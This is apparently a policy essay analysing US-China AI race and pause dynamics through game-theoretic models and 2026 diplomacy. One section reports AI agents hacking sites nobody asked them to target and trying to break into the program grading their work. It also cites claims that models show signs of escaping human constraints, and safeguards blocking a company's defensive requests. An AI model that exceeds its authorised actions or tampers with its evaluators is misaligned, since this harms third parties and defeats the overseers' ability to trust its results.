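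A follower may be more willing to take risks than a leader. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a follower that is not very capable, or is only moderately hostile to the leader, avoids a risky technology unless it catches up. In a more bitter rivalry, a capable follower may take the risk before catching up.

### When acceleration pays

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American research organization RAND, offer a simpler test. Two states each choose a normal or an accelerated pace, and exactly one of them will build AGI first. If they choose the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either state costs both of them c, which stands for the expected harm from a catastrophe. When its rival keeps to the normal pace, a state gains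 by accelerating if

(0.5 − x) × prize > c

where the prize is how much more the first state gets than the second. If the prize is 100 and x is 20 percent, accelerating alone raises a state's chance of being first from 50 to 80 percent, which is worth 30. The states are in a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 30 and a stag hunt if it is above.

In this model, no state holds back while its rival accelerates, however large c is. The rival has already exposed both states to the full danger, so the other state can accelerate without adding to it. This would change if two accelerating states were more dangerous than one, a possibility that Abraham and colleagues leave for later work.

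They also consider a race with many rounds, in which states earn something from lesser AI advances until AGI arrives. Suppose c is 20, so a single decision would be a prisoner's dilemma. In each round without AGI, a state earns 5 if both keep to the normal pace, 4 if both accelerate and 7 if it alone accelerates. If each state would respond to cheating by accelerating permanently, both can keep to the normal pace as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any round is below about 65 percent. Above that, the expected loss of future cooperation is too small to deter cheating. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, likewise finds that accumulating risks could create conditions for cooperation.

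### How bad would losing control have to be?

Roussel and colleagues calculate when a state would pause in a two-state competition to build artificial superintelligence. Each state either races or pauses to make its system as safe as possible. Even after a pause, one of them eventually wins the competition.

A state gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when W is 1. If the winner loses control of its system, both states get −C. The chance of this is 15 percent if the winner raced and zero if it paused. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent figure on surveys of AI researchers, in which 38 to 51 percent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more.

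Who wins also depends on the leader's lead in capability and on uncertainty about what building superintelligence will take, which is set here at 0.1. If both states make the same choice, a state with no lead has a 50 percent chance of winning, and one with a lead of 0.1 has a 73 percent chance. Racing while the other state pauses improves a state's chances as much as an extra lead of 0.15 would.

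Take two level states with W at 1. If both pause, each can expect 0.5. If one races alone, its chance of winning rises to 82 percent, but 15 percent of those wins end in disaster, so it can expect

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

This falls to 0.5 when C is about 1.6. Above that, each state would rather pause as long as the other does.

The general conditions are

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−b))q / (1 − s) − 1, to pause if the rival pauses

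C ≥ sW(e^b − 1)q / (1 − s) − 1, to pause even if the rival races

where q is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice, s is the 85 percent chance that a winner that raced keeps control, and b is the advantage of racing divided by the uncertainty, or 1.5. With W at 1, the conditions give these thresholds.

| State | Rival's chance of winning (q) | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause while the rival races |
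|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two level states | 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Leader, ahead by 0.1 | 27% | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| Follower, behind by 0.1 | 73% | 2.8 | 13.4 |

The follower needs to fear the disaster more than the leader does because it has more to gain by cutting corners. Racing alone raises the follower's chance of winning from 27 to 62 percent, but the leader's only from 73 to 92 percent. If W fell to 0.7, so that second place was worth 0.3, the follower's threshold would drop from 2.8 to about 1.7. Promising the loser a share of the benefits could therefore encourage a pause as much as a large increase in fear would.

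### Four possible outcomes

Roussel and colleagues name four situations that the thresholds can produce. In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, which is a stag hunt, both pause if each expects the other to. In Subversion, the leader pauses but the follower races. In Safe Harmony, both pause without needing to trust each other. The table shows the values of C that produce each one when W is 1.

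| Size of the lead | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

Diplomacy to build trust would help most between evenly matched states, where the range for Trust is widest. It would do nothing for a leader 0.2 ahead, because the follower's problem is then temptation rather than fear.

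Safe Harmony is possible because Roussel and colleagues assume that the danger depends only on how careful the winner is. A state that pauses while its rival races may still win, so its pause makes the world safer. In the RAND model, pausing alone does not reduce the danger, so a state always races if its rival does.

The answer also depends heavily on the 15 percent figure. In the model, racing speeds a state up by exactly as much as it raises the risk, so a less dangerous race also brings less of an advantage. A government might instead believe that skipping precautions saves a lot of time at little risk. This table shows how high C would have to be for two evenly matched states to pause together under each assumption.

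| Chance that a winner that raced loses control | C needed if a safer race is also a slower one | C needed if racing always brings the same advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 5% | 2.9 | 6.8 |
| 1% | 3.8 | 38 |

Almost anyone who thinks extinction is much worse than coming second would accept a C of 1.6. Governments are more likely to disagree about the probability, and one that puts it at 1 percent may need a C of 38 before it pauses.

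Roussel and colleagues argue that governments and the public increasingly see a loss of control as harmful. They cite opinion polls and three documents from 2023: an open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, a declaration on AI risk signed by 28 countries, and an American order on sharing safety information, which no longer applies. This is good evidence of growing concern but weak evidence that either government has come close to the thresholds, because signing a declaration didn't require anyone to give up a chance of winning.

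### When one state is more afraid than the other

The model gives both states the same C, and Roussel and colleagues leave differences in belief for future work. But each state's threshold contains only its own C, so the effect of a difference is easy to work out.

If two states are level and one has a C of 3 and the other a C of 1, both race. The less worried state races whatever the other does, and the more worried one then races too because its C is far below 8.9.

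When one state is ahead, unequal exposure is much more harmful if the follower is the less exposed state. With a lead of 0.1, a pause is possible if the leader's C is only 0.5 and the follower's is 3, but both states race if the leader's C is 3 and the follower's is 0.5.

A side payment could solve this. In the last example, the follower can expect about 0.27 if both pause and 0.48 if it races alone, so it would need about 0.21 to keep to a pause. The leader can expect 0.73 from a joint pause and 0.17 from a race, so it would still be much better off after paying. But it would be giving its main rival something worth a fifth of the prize.

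Both governments could also underestimate the danger. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect policymakers with no experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. They think this makes a preventive attack on a rival's AI program less likely. But such dismissal would also keep both governments' estimates of C low.

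None of these payoffs includes a separate concern for gaps, though hostility between the states raises W. Adding that concern, Grieco's k, makes a pause harder to reach. Suppose two states are level and W is 0.7, so the winner gets 1 and the loser 0.3. A state with a k of 0.5 values winning at 1.35 and losing at −0.05, while a disaster that hurts both equally leaves no gap. The state will now pause only if C is at least about 2.3, up from about 0.8. A shared danger can therefore still outweigh the comparison of gains, but only if it is nearly three times as bad as before.

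### Why a pause gets harder to keep

Roussel and colleagues treat a pause as a single decision, but states would have to keep it up for months or years. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how long they could. In the main example, the follower is six months behind, and 81 percent of its initial progress comes from learning what the leader has already discovered. If only the leader stopped, the follower would take 12 months to catch up, because it would have less and less left to learn.

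In a mutual pause, neither state's AI systems become more capable, but Gan assumes that both states keep doubling their computing power every six months. The later a state starts cheating, the faster it can therefore work. The follower still has the same gap to close, but closing it takes less time, so the leader has less time to discover the cheating and respond.

Each state gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. If one secretly gets ahead, it gets 3.2 and its rival gets 0.6. If the rival finds out in time, it restarts its own program and both get 1. A state keeps an agreement to pause if it thinks there is at least a 32 percent chance that its rival would catch it in time, because at 32 percent the expected payoff from cheating is 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1, or about 2.5.

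As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors have to look harder to keep that chance at 32 percent. Neither state will accept a loss of more than 1.5 from these inspections, because each gains only 1.5 by pausing instead of racing.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, for each state | Is the pause still worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
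| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the states could sustain the pause until month 31.8, near the end of Gan's 36-month period. If monitoring cost twice as much, they could not start a pause. If computing power doubled every three months, they could sustain the pause for only 10.9 months. For comparison, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a five-year pause.

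Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The conclusion that a pause gets harder over time is more reliable, as long as both states keep adding chips. An agreement that also limited chips would avoid much of the problem.

Closer rivals have less time to react. A follower six months behind the leader but with equal computing power could catch up in 4.4 months without learning anything from the leader. Deterring that follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than the states would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, they could start a pause but would have to end it sooner.

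These results also depend on Gan's assumption that a leader suffers a serious loss once the follower overtakes it, even temporarily. In the main example, a leader that waited out the full pause while the follower cheated would still be first to build an AI system better than human experts in every field. If governments cared only about who built such a system first, the follower would have little reason to cheat.

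### What the pause does to each side's position

Gan's payoffs leave out much of the dispute over relative gains, because each state gets half of the strategic control that AI brings whether they pause or race. In practice, the two sides would disagree about which of them a pause favored.

Even a small shift in how a pause divides control changes how long the agreement could last. Suppose a race would divide control equally, but a pause would give the leader 55 percent. The follower would gain less from the pause and have more reason to cheat, so the agreement could last only about 5 months instead of 18.9. If the pause gave the follower 55 percent instead, the agreement could last about 25 months, since the follower is the state with less reason to wait. A shift of 10 points in either direction would rule out a pause.

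Those figures assume that each state cares only about its own payoff. If a state also cares about the gap between its payoff and its rival's, cheating becomes more attractive because it puts the cheater 2.6 ahead. Once k is above about 0.28, the two states can't start a pause at Gan's monitoring cost, even though a pause would treat them equally. Snidal found the same effect in the prisoner's dilemma.

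A greater danger does not always make a pause easier to keep. The payoffs above assume that a race has a 40 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. In Gan's simulation of AI development, that chance starts at 80 percent. A state that caught its rival cheating would then rather keep waiting than join the race, so the threat to restart would not deter the rival. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the threat becomes believable after about six months. The states could then hold each other to the agreement, but only until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race has a 28 percent chance of catastrophe, a pause is worth so little that the states would abandon it almost at once.

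Gan estimates that the agreement could last 25.5 months instead of 18.9 if it also required the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. Each state would gain more from complying but no more from cheating.

The benefit of a pause also depends on what happens after one state wins. In Gan's simulation, a mutual 24-month pause cuts the chance of catastrophe to 7 percent if the first state to finish can then prevent the other's program from causing one, but the chance is 79 percent if the other program carries on. Roussel and colleagues also assume that the race stops when one state succeeds. A government that doubted that the race would stop would see less value in both pausing and winning.

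### Paying the follower with technology

A leader that tried to pay the follower to hold back would have trouble making its promise believable, because it could stop paying installments once it was too far ahead for the follower to catch up. Paying everything at once would avoid that problem, but the follower could then take the money and race anyway.

In *The IAEA Solution*, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager suggest that the leader offer the follower knowledge instead. The follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This knowledge keeps the follower close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks its promise, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep it. They find that such a deal can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

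The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology.

Stafford and Trager find that when the prize for winning is large, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A follower that is far behind cannot threaten the leader enough to get a deal, while one that is almost level has too good a chance of winning to give up.

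Under Roussel and colleagues' thresholds, a leader might accept a smaller lead because doing so can make the follower willing to pause. Suppose C is 2.5 for both states and W is 1. With a lead of 0.1, they race because the follower would pause only if C were at least 2.8. If the leader shares enough technology to halve its lead, the follower's threshold falls to 2.2 and the leader's is about 1, so both will pause if they trust each other. The leader's chance of winning falls from 73 to 62 percent, but its expected payoff rises from about 0.25 to 0.62.

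In Gan's model, by contrast, a smaller lead gives the leader less time to respond if the follower cheats. Sharing technology could persuade the follower to accept a pause, but it would also make the pause harder to enforce. The leader could reduce this risk by sharing only discoveries that would not help anyone build more powerful AI, such as new medicines. But a follower that received only medicines would fall behind in AI, and could no longer threaten to resume the race if the leader stopped sharing them.

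## What the United States and China have done about AI risk

In 2026 the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips and, in the same months, opened talks with Beijing about the dangers of AI. It did not offer China technology in exchange for restraint. Each government says that much of the danger comes from the other.

### Whom each side blames

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side of the AI talks, said in November that American companies had to keep their lead as a defense against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. He gave no evidence for this in the remarks carried by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

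American officials also accuse Chinese companies of distillation, or training a model on the answers of a more advanced one. They called these efforts "aggressive, malicious", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). The accusations intensified after July, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a strong model that anyone can download. But the complaint is mostly about relative gains. Distillation helps a rival catch up cheaply, and it adds to the danger only if the copy is less safe than the model the rival would otherwise have built.

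China replied that the United States wants to hold back Chinese companies and build a "monopoly of the AI industry". In July, Chinese state media and commentators went further and claimed that Washington had asked for talks on AI because it feared it was losing the race (Asia Times, 2026). The commentators were in no position to know Washington's motives.

In November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published an essay signed Qing Yuan (2026), *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*. It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI might develop goals at odds with human intentions during an intelligence explosion and might even threaten human survival. Chinese leaders had been saying for some time that AI must stay under human control, but few had described the danger so starkly.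 *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American institute that studies the risk of losing control of AI, collects their statements.

The same essay blames "certain countries" for repeatedly imposing export controls and for forming small clubs that leave out poorer nations. It argues that this behavior has destroyed the trust that great powers would need to control military AI or assess risks together. The author accepts that everyone faces the danger and blames the United States, though not by name, for the failure to deal with it.

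### What happened at the American companies

The best-documented incidents came from American companies. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, disclosed that models they were still using internally had hacked other organizations' sites. The worst case involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program grading their work.

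Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was writing about a competitor, but he acknowledged similar, less severe incidents at his own company. The actual damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the United Nations Security Council that his team had tried to defend itself with American models, but their safeguards blocked the requests. The team used a downloadable Chinese model instead, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). A Chinese model of the kind that worries Bessent therefore helped to stop a danger for which an American company was responsible.

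### Who is more exposed to what

Neither government has published an estimate of how much it would lose from each danger, so the third column below is a judgment based on the public record.

| Danger | Who adds most to it | Who is more exposed | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | American companies, which have the most capable systems | Unclear, and about equal in the worst case | The companies disclosed the July incidents themselves. Chinese companies may have had incidents that they kept quiet |
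| Misuse by criminals or terrorists | Anyone who releases a capable model without strong safeguards, including Chinese companies | Whoever has the worst-protected networks | Mostly assertion. *Qiushi* mentions AI attacks on water and power systems in several cities in 2026 but names none of them |
| Military accidents | Both militaries | Both, along with China's neighbors | Both governments acknowledge the danger |

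The Center for American Progress report *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) infers that Beijing fears an American company's system more than a Chinese one. It reasons that the Chinese Communist Party believes it can control its own companies, while an American company under pressure from investors might rush out a model it can't control, causing chaos that could threaten the party's hold on power. This is plausible, but it is an American think tank's guess about Chinese thinking.

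If the guess is right, China is exposed to a danger it does little to cause. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta would expect it to push for strict limits and to want them applied to American companies first. A post from the state broadcaster CCTV in early September fits this expectation. CCTV set two conditions for talks: the two sides had to separate real security threats from mere technological competition, and the United States had to prove that any rules would bind its own companies too. It singled out Anthropic and suggested that Washington investigate its own companies and have outsiders audit them before asking China to restrict anything.

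The Center for American Progress considers the second condition mostly met because state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require independent audits starting in 2028. That seems generous, since these are actions by individual states and the federal government has kept its own rules for testing models secret.

Both governments also have an incentive to exaggerate, like the one Barclay and Benard observed in their experiments, so the governments' agreements are better evidence than their accusations.

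### From May to September

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May and agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first session took place four months later.

On September 8, Bessent dismissed the idea of a pause, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Taken literally, this is the reasoning of a player in a stag hunt, who would hold back if the other player did. It is also a convenient argument for a government that doesn't want to pause at all. The Center for American Progress notes both readings. Only the U.S. response to a Chinese offer to pause could show which is correct.

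A few days later Amodei proposed a three-step plan for slowing down without waiting for China. Each leading company would first give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, which Anthropic committed to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could check that everyone was complying.

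Amodei thought that even one or two extra years before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He also wanted the United States to keep its lead and keep slowing China down by restricting Chinese purchases of the most advanced chips. In effect, he was asking China to cooperate on a slowdown while remaining behind.

China's foreign ministry responded within days, saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a Cold War playbook. Neither response shows that China would refuse to slow down on other terms, since the ministry and the newspaper were both objecting to the part of the plan aimed at China.

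Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng held the first official session in New York, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in late September. The session was part of a round of trade talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. The Americans proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security.

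In public, Trump seemed to want no new rules. On the morning of the summit, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. Hours later, Xi said, standing beside him, that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, reports that in China's own account of the talks, Xi proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

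The agreement that followed was short. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents both governments' versions, which differ very little. Both announce the dialogue, the incident channel and another session in the autumn. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text calls it AI.

Neither text defines what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear what would be serious enough to report, or what a report would contain. This gap matters because the government with the most to report may also have the strongest reason to keep quiet, as with Covid-19. A channel is also no help if the other government doesn't answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, its defense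 secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing declined.

The AI items were part of a larger package. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries and extended a trade truce by two months, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

### Chips and the Shenzhen meeting

Roytburg lists looser chip controls among Xi's main requests in September. On November 16, three days before Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department instead announced tighter ones, in a rule on foreign data centers. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best American chips had been able to rent time on them in other countries. The department said it wanted to stop users from getting around existing restrictions this way, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced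 Computing Abroad* (2026). Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule also requires licenses for sales involving five more countries.

China could still buy the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, under license. Bessent said China had placed few orders because it was trying to build its own chips. A government that cared only about its immediate gains would have bought the H200. China seems willing to accept slower progress now so that a rival can't cut off its supply later. Grieco expects states to take this kind of long view.

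In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might stifle AI, and Xi again called for the two countries to coordinate on AI risks. China's official account mentioned no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The next day Bessent announced on television that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, but his wording shifted as he spoke. He first said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision made by AI, then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without a human. The first version would require human involvement when a drone chooses a target, while the last would let the drone choose alone as long as a person had ordered the operation. More than a week later, neither side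 had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi issued a joint statement in Lima on the need for human control over nuclear weapons. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* cites it as a sign that limited progress is possible. The statement was a precedent for the newer understanding, which covers more kinds of force but is known only from one official's description.

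Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Their main unfinished business is trade, including tariff cuts and the future of the truce.

### What each position would have predicted

Events have moved in the direction the common-threat hypothesis predicts. The United States and China, which had fought a trade war the year before, began official talks on AI within months of the first serious incidents. They have not agreed to give anything up, but this doesn't refute the hypothesis, because nobody has yet offered them a workable agreement to limit AI. It is also doubtful that Trump believes AI could ruin his country. The two governments may be in what Oye calls Deadlock.

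Concern about relative gains explains more of what Washington refused to do. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Unlike Bessent's remark about pausing, this objection would remain even if China kept every promise. The chip rules also suggest a concern about relative gains, because they cost American companies sales.

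Washington has treated Chinese models more leniently than a government that always compared its gains with a rival's would. In June it used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market for several weeks, and it later had OpenAI limit the release of another model. It exempted downloadable Chinese models from its testing framework after American technology companies objected to restrictions on them. According to the Center for American Progress, Chinese models now face far fewer restrictions in the United States than American ones do. American companies that use the Chinese models wanted to keep them, so domestic interests explain the leniency better than any theory of rivalry between states.

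The view that states compare gains only under certain conditions best fits the whole package. At the same meetings where they argued over chips, the two governments worked on cutting tariffs on about $30 billion of each other's goods, mostly things like farm products and holiday decorations. If either government worried about who would gain more from these cuts, the worry was not strong enough to end the plan. Even within the chip trade, the United States blocks the best chips but licenses weaker ones. This roughly matches Powell's model, in which a gap in gains matters more when a rival can turn it into force.

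Evidence of free riding is harder to find. A Chinese government that only wanted others to make the sacrifices for safety should have welcomed Amodei's essay, because the head of a leading American company was offering to slow down and bear the losses himself. Instead, it denounced him. This evidence is inconclusive because the essay also called for chip controls, and a free rider would object to bearing that burden. China's response to a proposal for an American slowdown without any measures against China would be more informative.

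### Did they agree only on what changes the balance least?

The Center for American Progress proposed five outcomes for the September talks. The table adds other items from the year's negotiations and orders them by how much each could affect the two countries' relative power.

| Item | How it could affect the balance | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | Hardly at all | Agreed |
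| Channel for AI incidents | Slightly, if a report reveals what a system can do | Agreed |
| Human involvement in major military decisions | Slightly, as long as nobody checks and neither side gives up a weapon | Agreed, according to Bessent |
| Exchange of methods for testing models | Somewhat, since good tests also help developers improve a system | Bessent expected it, but neither side has described any exchange |
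| Open publication of research on controlling AI | Somewhat, since a more controllable system is more useful | Not agreed |
| Shared definition of a danger that would justify slowing down | Considerably, since it could lead to limits on the leader | Not agreed |
| Sales of the most advanced chips | Greatly | The United States tightened its controls |

The ordering is rough, and people could dispute the middle rows, but everything the two sides settled is near the top.

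Ben Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, offer a better way to judge the middle rows. They ask whether cooperating on a topic would advance dangerous capabilities in general, help the rival more than oneself, expose sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a flaw in shared software. They conclude that research on verification (ways to check what another party is doing with its AI systems) and shared protocols (such as common procedures for handling an incident) look suitable.

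The incident channel belongs in the second group, and the two governments could make it more useful at little risk by agreeing on what to report. Scientists from both countries could also safely study how to verify that a data center is not training a forbidden model, but using the method would be harder. Chatham House, a British policy institute, argues that China can't accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights, and that the United States sees no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home. Coe and Vaynman's point about inspections applies here, because the inspectors would be looking at what each side most wants to hide.

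### The precedent of nuclear weapon locks

The United States has faced a similar choice before. In the early 1960s it began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone without the code from setting them off. American officials described the idea in public, partly hoping the Soviet Union would copy it. A lock that stopped a rogue Soviet officer from firing a bomb made Americans safer without making the bomb more powerful.

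The United States was later less willing to share its lock technology. In the early 1990s the Clinton administration decided not to share it with China because it feared revealing too much about American weapons. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States helped Pakistan guard its nuclear arsenal but again withheld the locks. Pakistani officials, for their part, worried that an American lock might contain a hidden switch that could disable their warheads.

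The idea of a lock spread easily between enemies, but the engineering was hard to share even between partners. The same may happen with AI. A government loses nothing by announcing that developers should test whether a model is deceiving them. But showing a rival's engineers how to run the test on a real system could reveal how the system works, and the rival might not trust a tool it hadn't built.

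The Center for American Progress argues that research on controlling AI should be public because such methods give no lasting advantage. It also argues that the United States might gain by publishing them even if China published nothing, since Chinese models would become safer for everyone who downloads them. The claim about advantage is the weak point, because a method of control can also make the product better. Researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make AI systems do what people intended, and companies then used it to turn language models into popular chatbots. A rival given the next such method could expect a commercial benefit as well as a safer system.

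### Small steps and low trust

Another explanation for the modest results is that governments that distrust each other usually start with steps that require little of either side and need no inspection. The *Qiushi* essay openly recommends this approach, starting with climate warnings, public health monitoring, disaster relief and useful services for ordinary people, and building trust through projects that produce visible results. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University made a similar argument before the September summit, saying in an Associated Press story carried by ABC News that the two presidents only needed to create political space by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries.

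The list of agreements doesn't show whether distrust or concern about relative gains better explains the limits on cooperation, because the agreements that least affect the balance of power also require the least sacrifice and trust. Chip sales offer a little more evidence. They would earn the United States money without requiring it to rely on a Chinese promise to slow down. If distrust of promises were the only problem, sales should be among the easiest steps. Washington's refusal to sell suggests that it is also worried about what China would do with its gains.

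The two explanations also predict different next steps. If trust is the obstacle, a working channel should lead to exchanges of test methods and then to shared limits. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests only two months later, though limits on missiles took another nine years. If relative gains are the obstacle, progress should stop at the first item that threatens the American lead, however well the channel works. Bessent's promised exchange of testing practices would be an early sign, because it is the least sensitive item the two sides have not yet carried out.

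Low trust may be a result of competition over relative position rather than a separate cause. *Qiushi* attributes it to export controls, which the United States imposed to preserve its lead. Americans attribute it largely to Chinese copying, which narrows that lead.

### Why a longer slowdown may need China

In November, Amodei (2026) praised the White House for the incident channel in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and again called for coordination with China alongside chip controls. Most of the essay concerned American law, including a proposed waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to help build the next one. He still rejected a pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

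The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that has proposed a five-year pause, thinks this is far from enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. The group estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months.

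To see why the length of the lead matters so much, suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader is eight months ahead and halves its speed.

| Follower's speed | How long before the follower catches up | Delay the leader gains for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 16 months | 8 months |
| Three-quarters speed, because of chip controls | 32 months | 16 months |
| Half speed, under an agreement | Never | As long as the agreement lasts |

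Chip controls double the delay in this example, which supports Amodei's view that they gain time. If one or two years is enough, controls and a slowdown at home might almost suffice. To gain five years, though, the leader would have to run at half speed for ten years, and the controls would have to keep the follower below about 57 percent of full speed throughout. The follower could also learn from the leader's discoveries, as in Gan's model, and catch up sooner.

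Amodei and Lifland therefore disagree mainly about how long safety research will take, and nobody can check either estimate in advance. Lifland does not believe anyone is within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to make superintelligent AI safe.

Lifland recommends that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the United States had an eight-month lead and stopped completely, it would have about eight months to get an answer before China caught up. China would know this and might prefer to negotiate slowly. If talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race, Lifland recommends that the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing, while finding ways to slow China down. That threat gives China a reason to accept a deal. But it also resembles the policy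 Beijing already accuses Washington of following, so Chinese officials might take it as proof that the offer to negotiate was never sincere.
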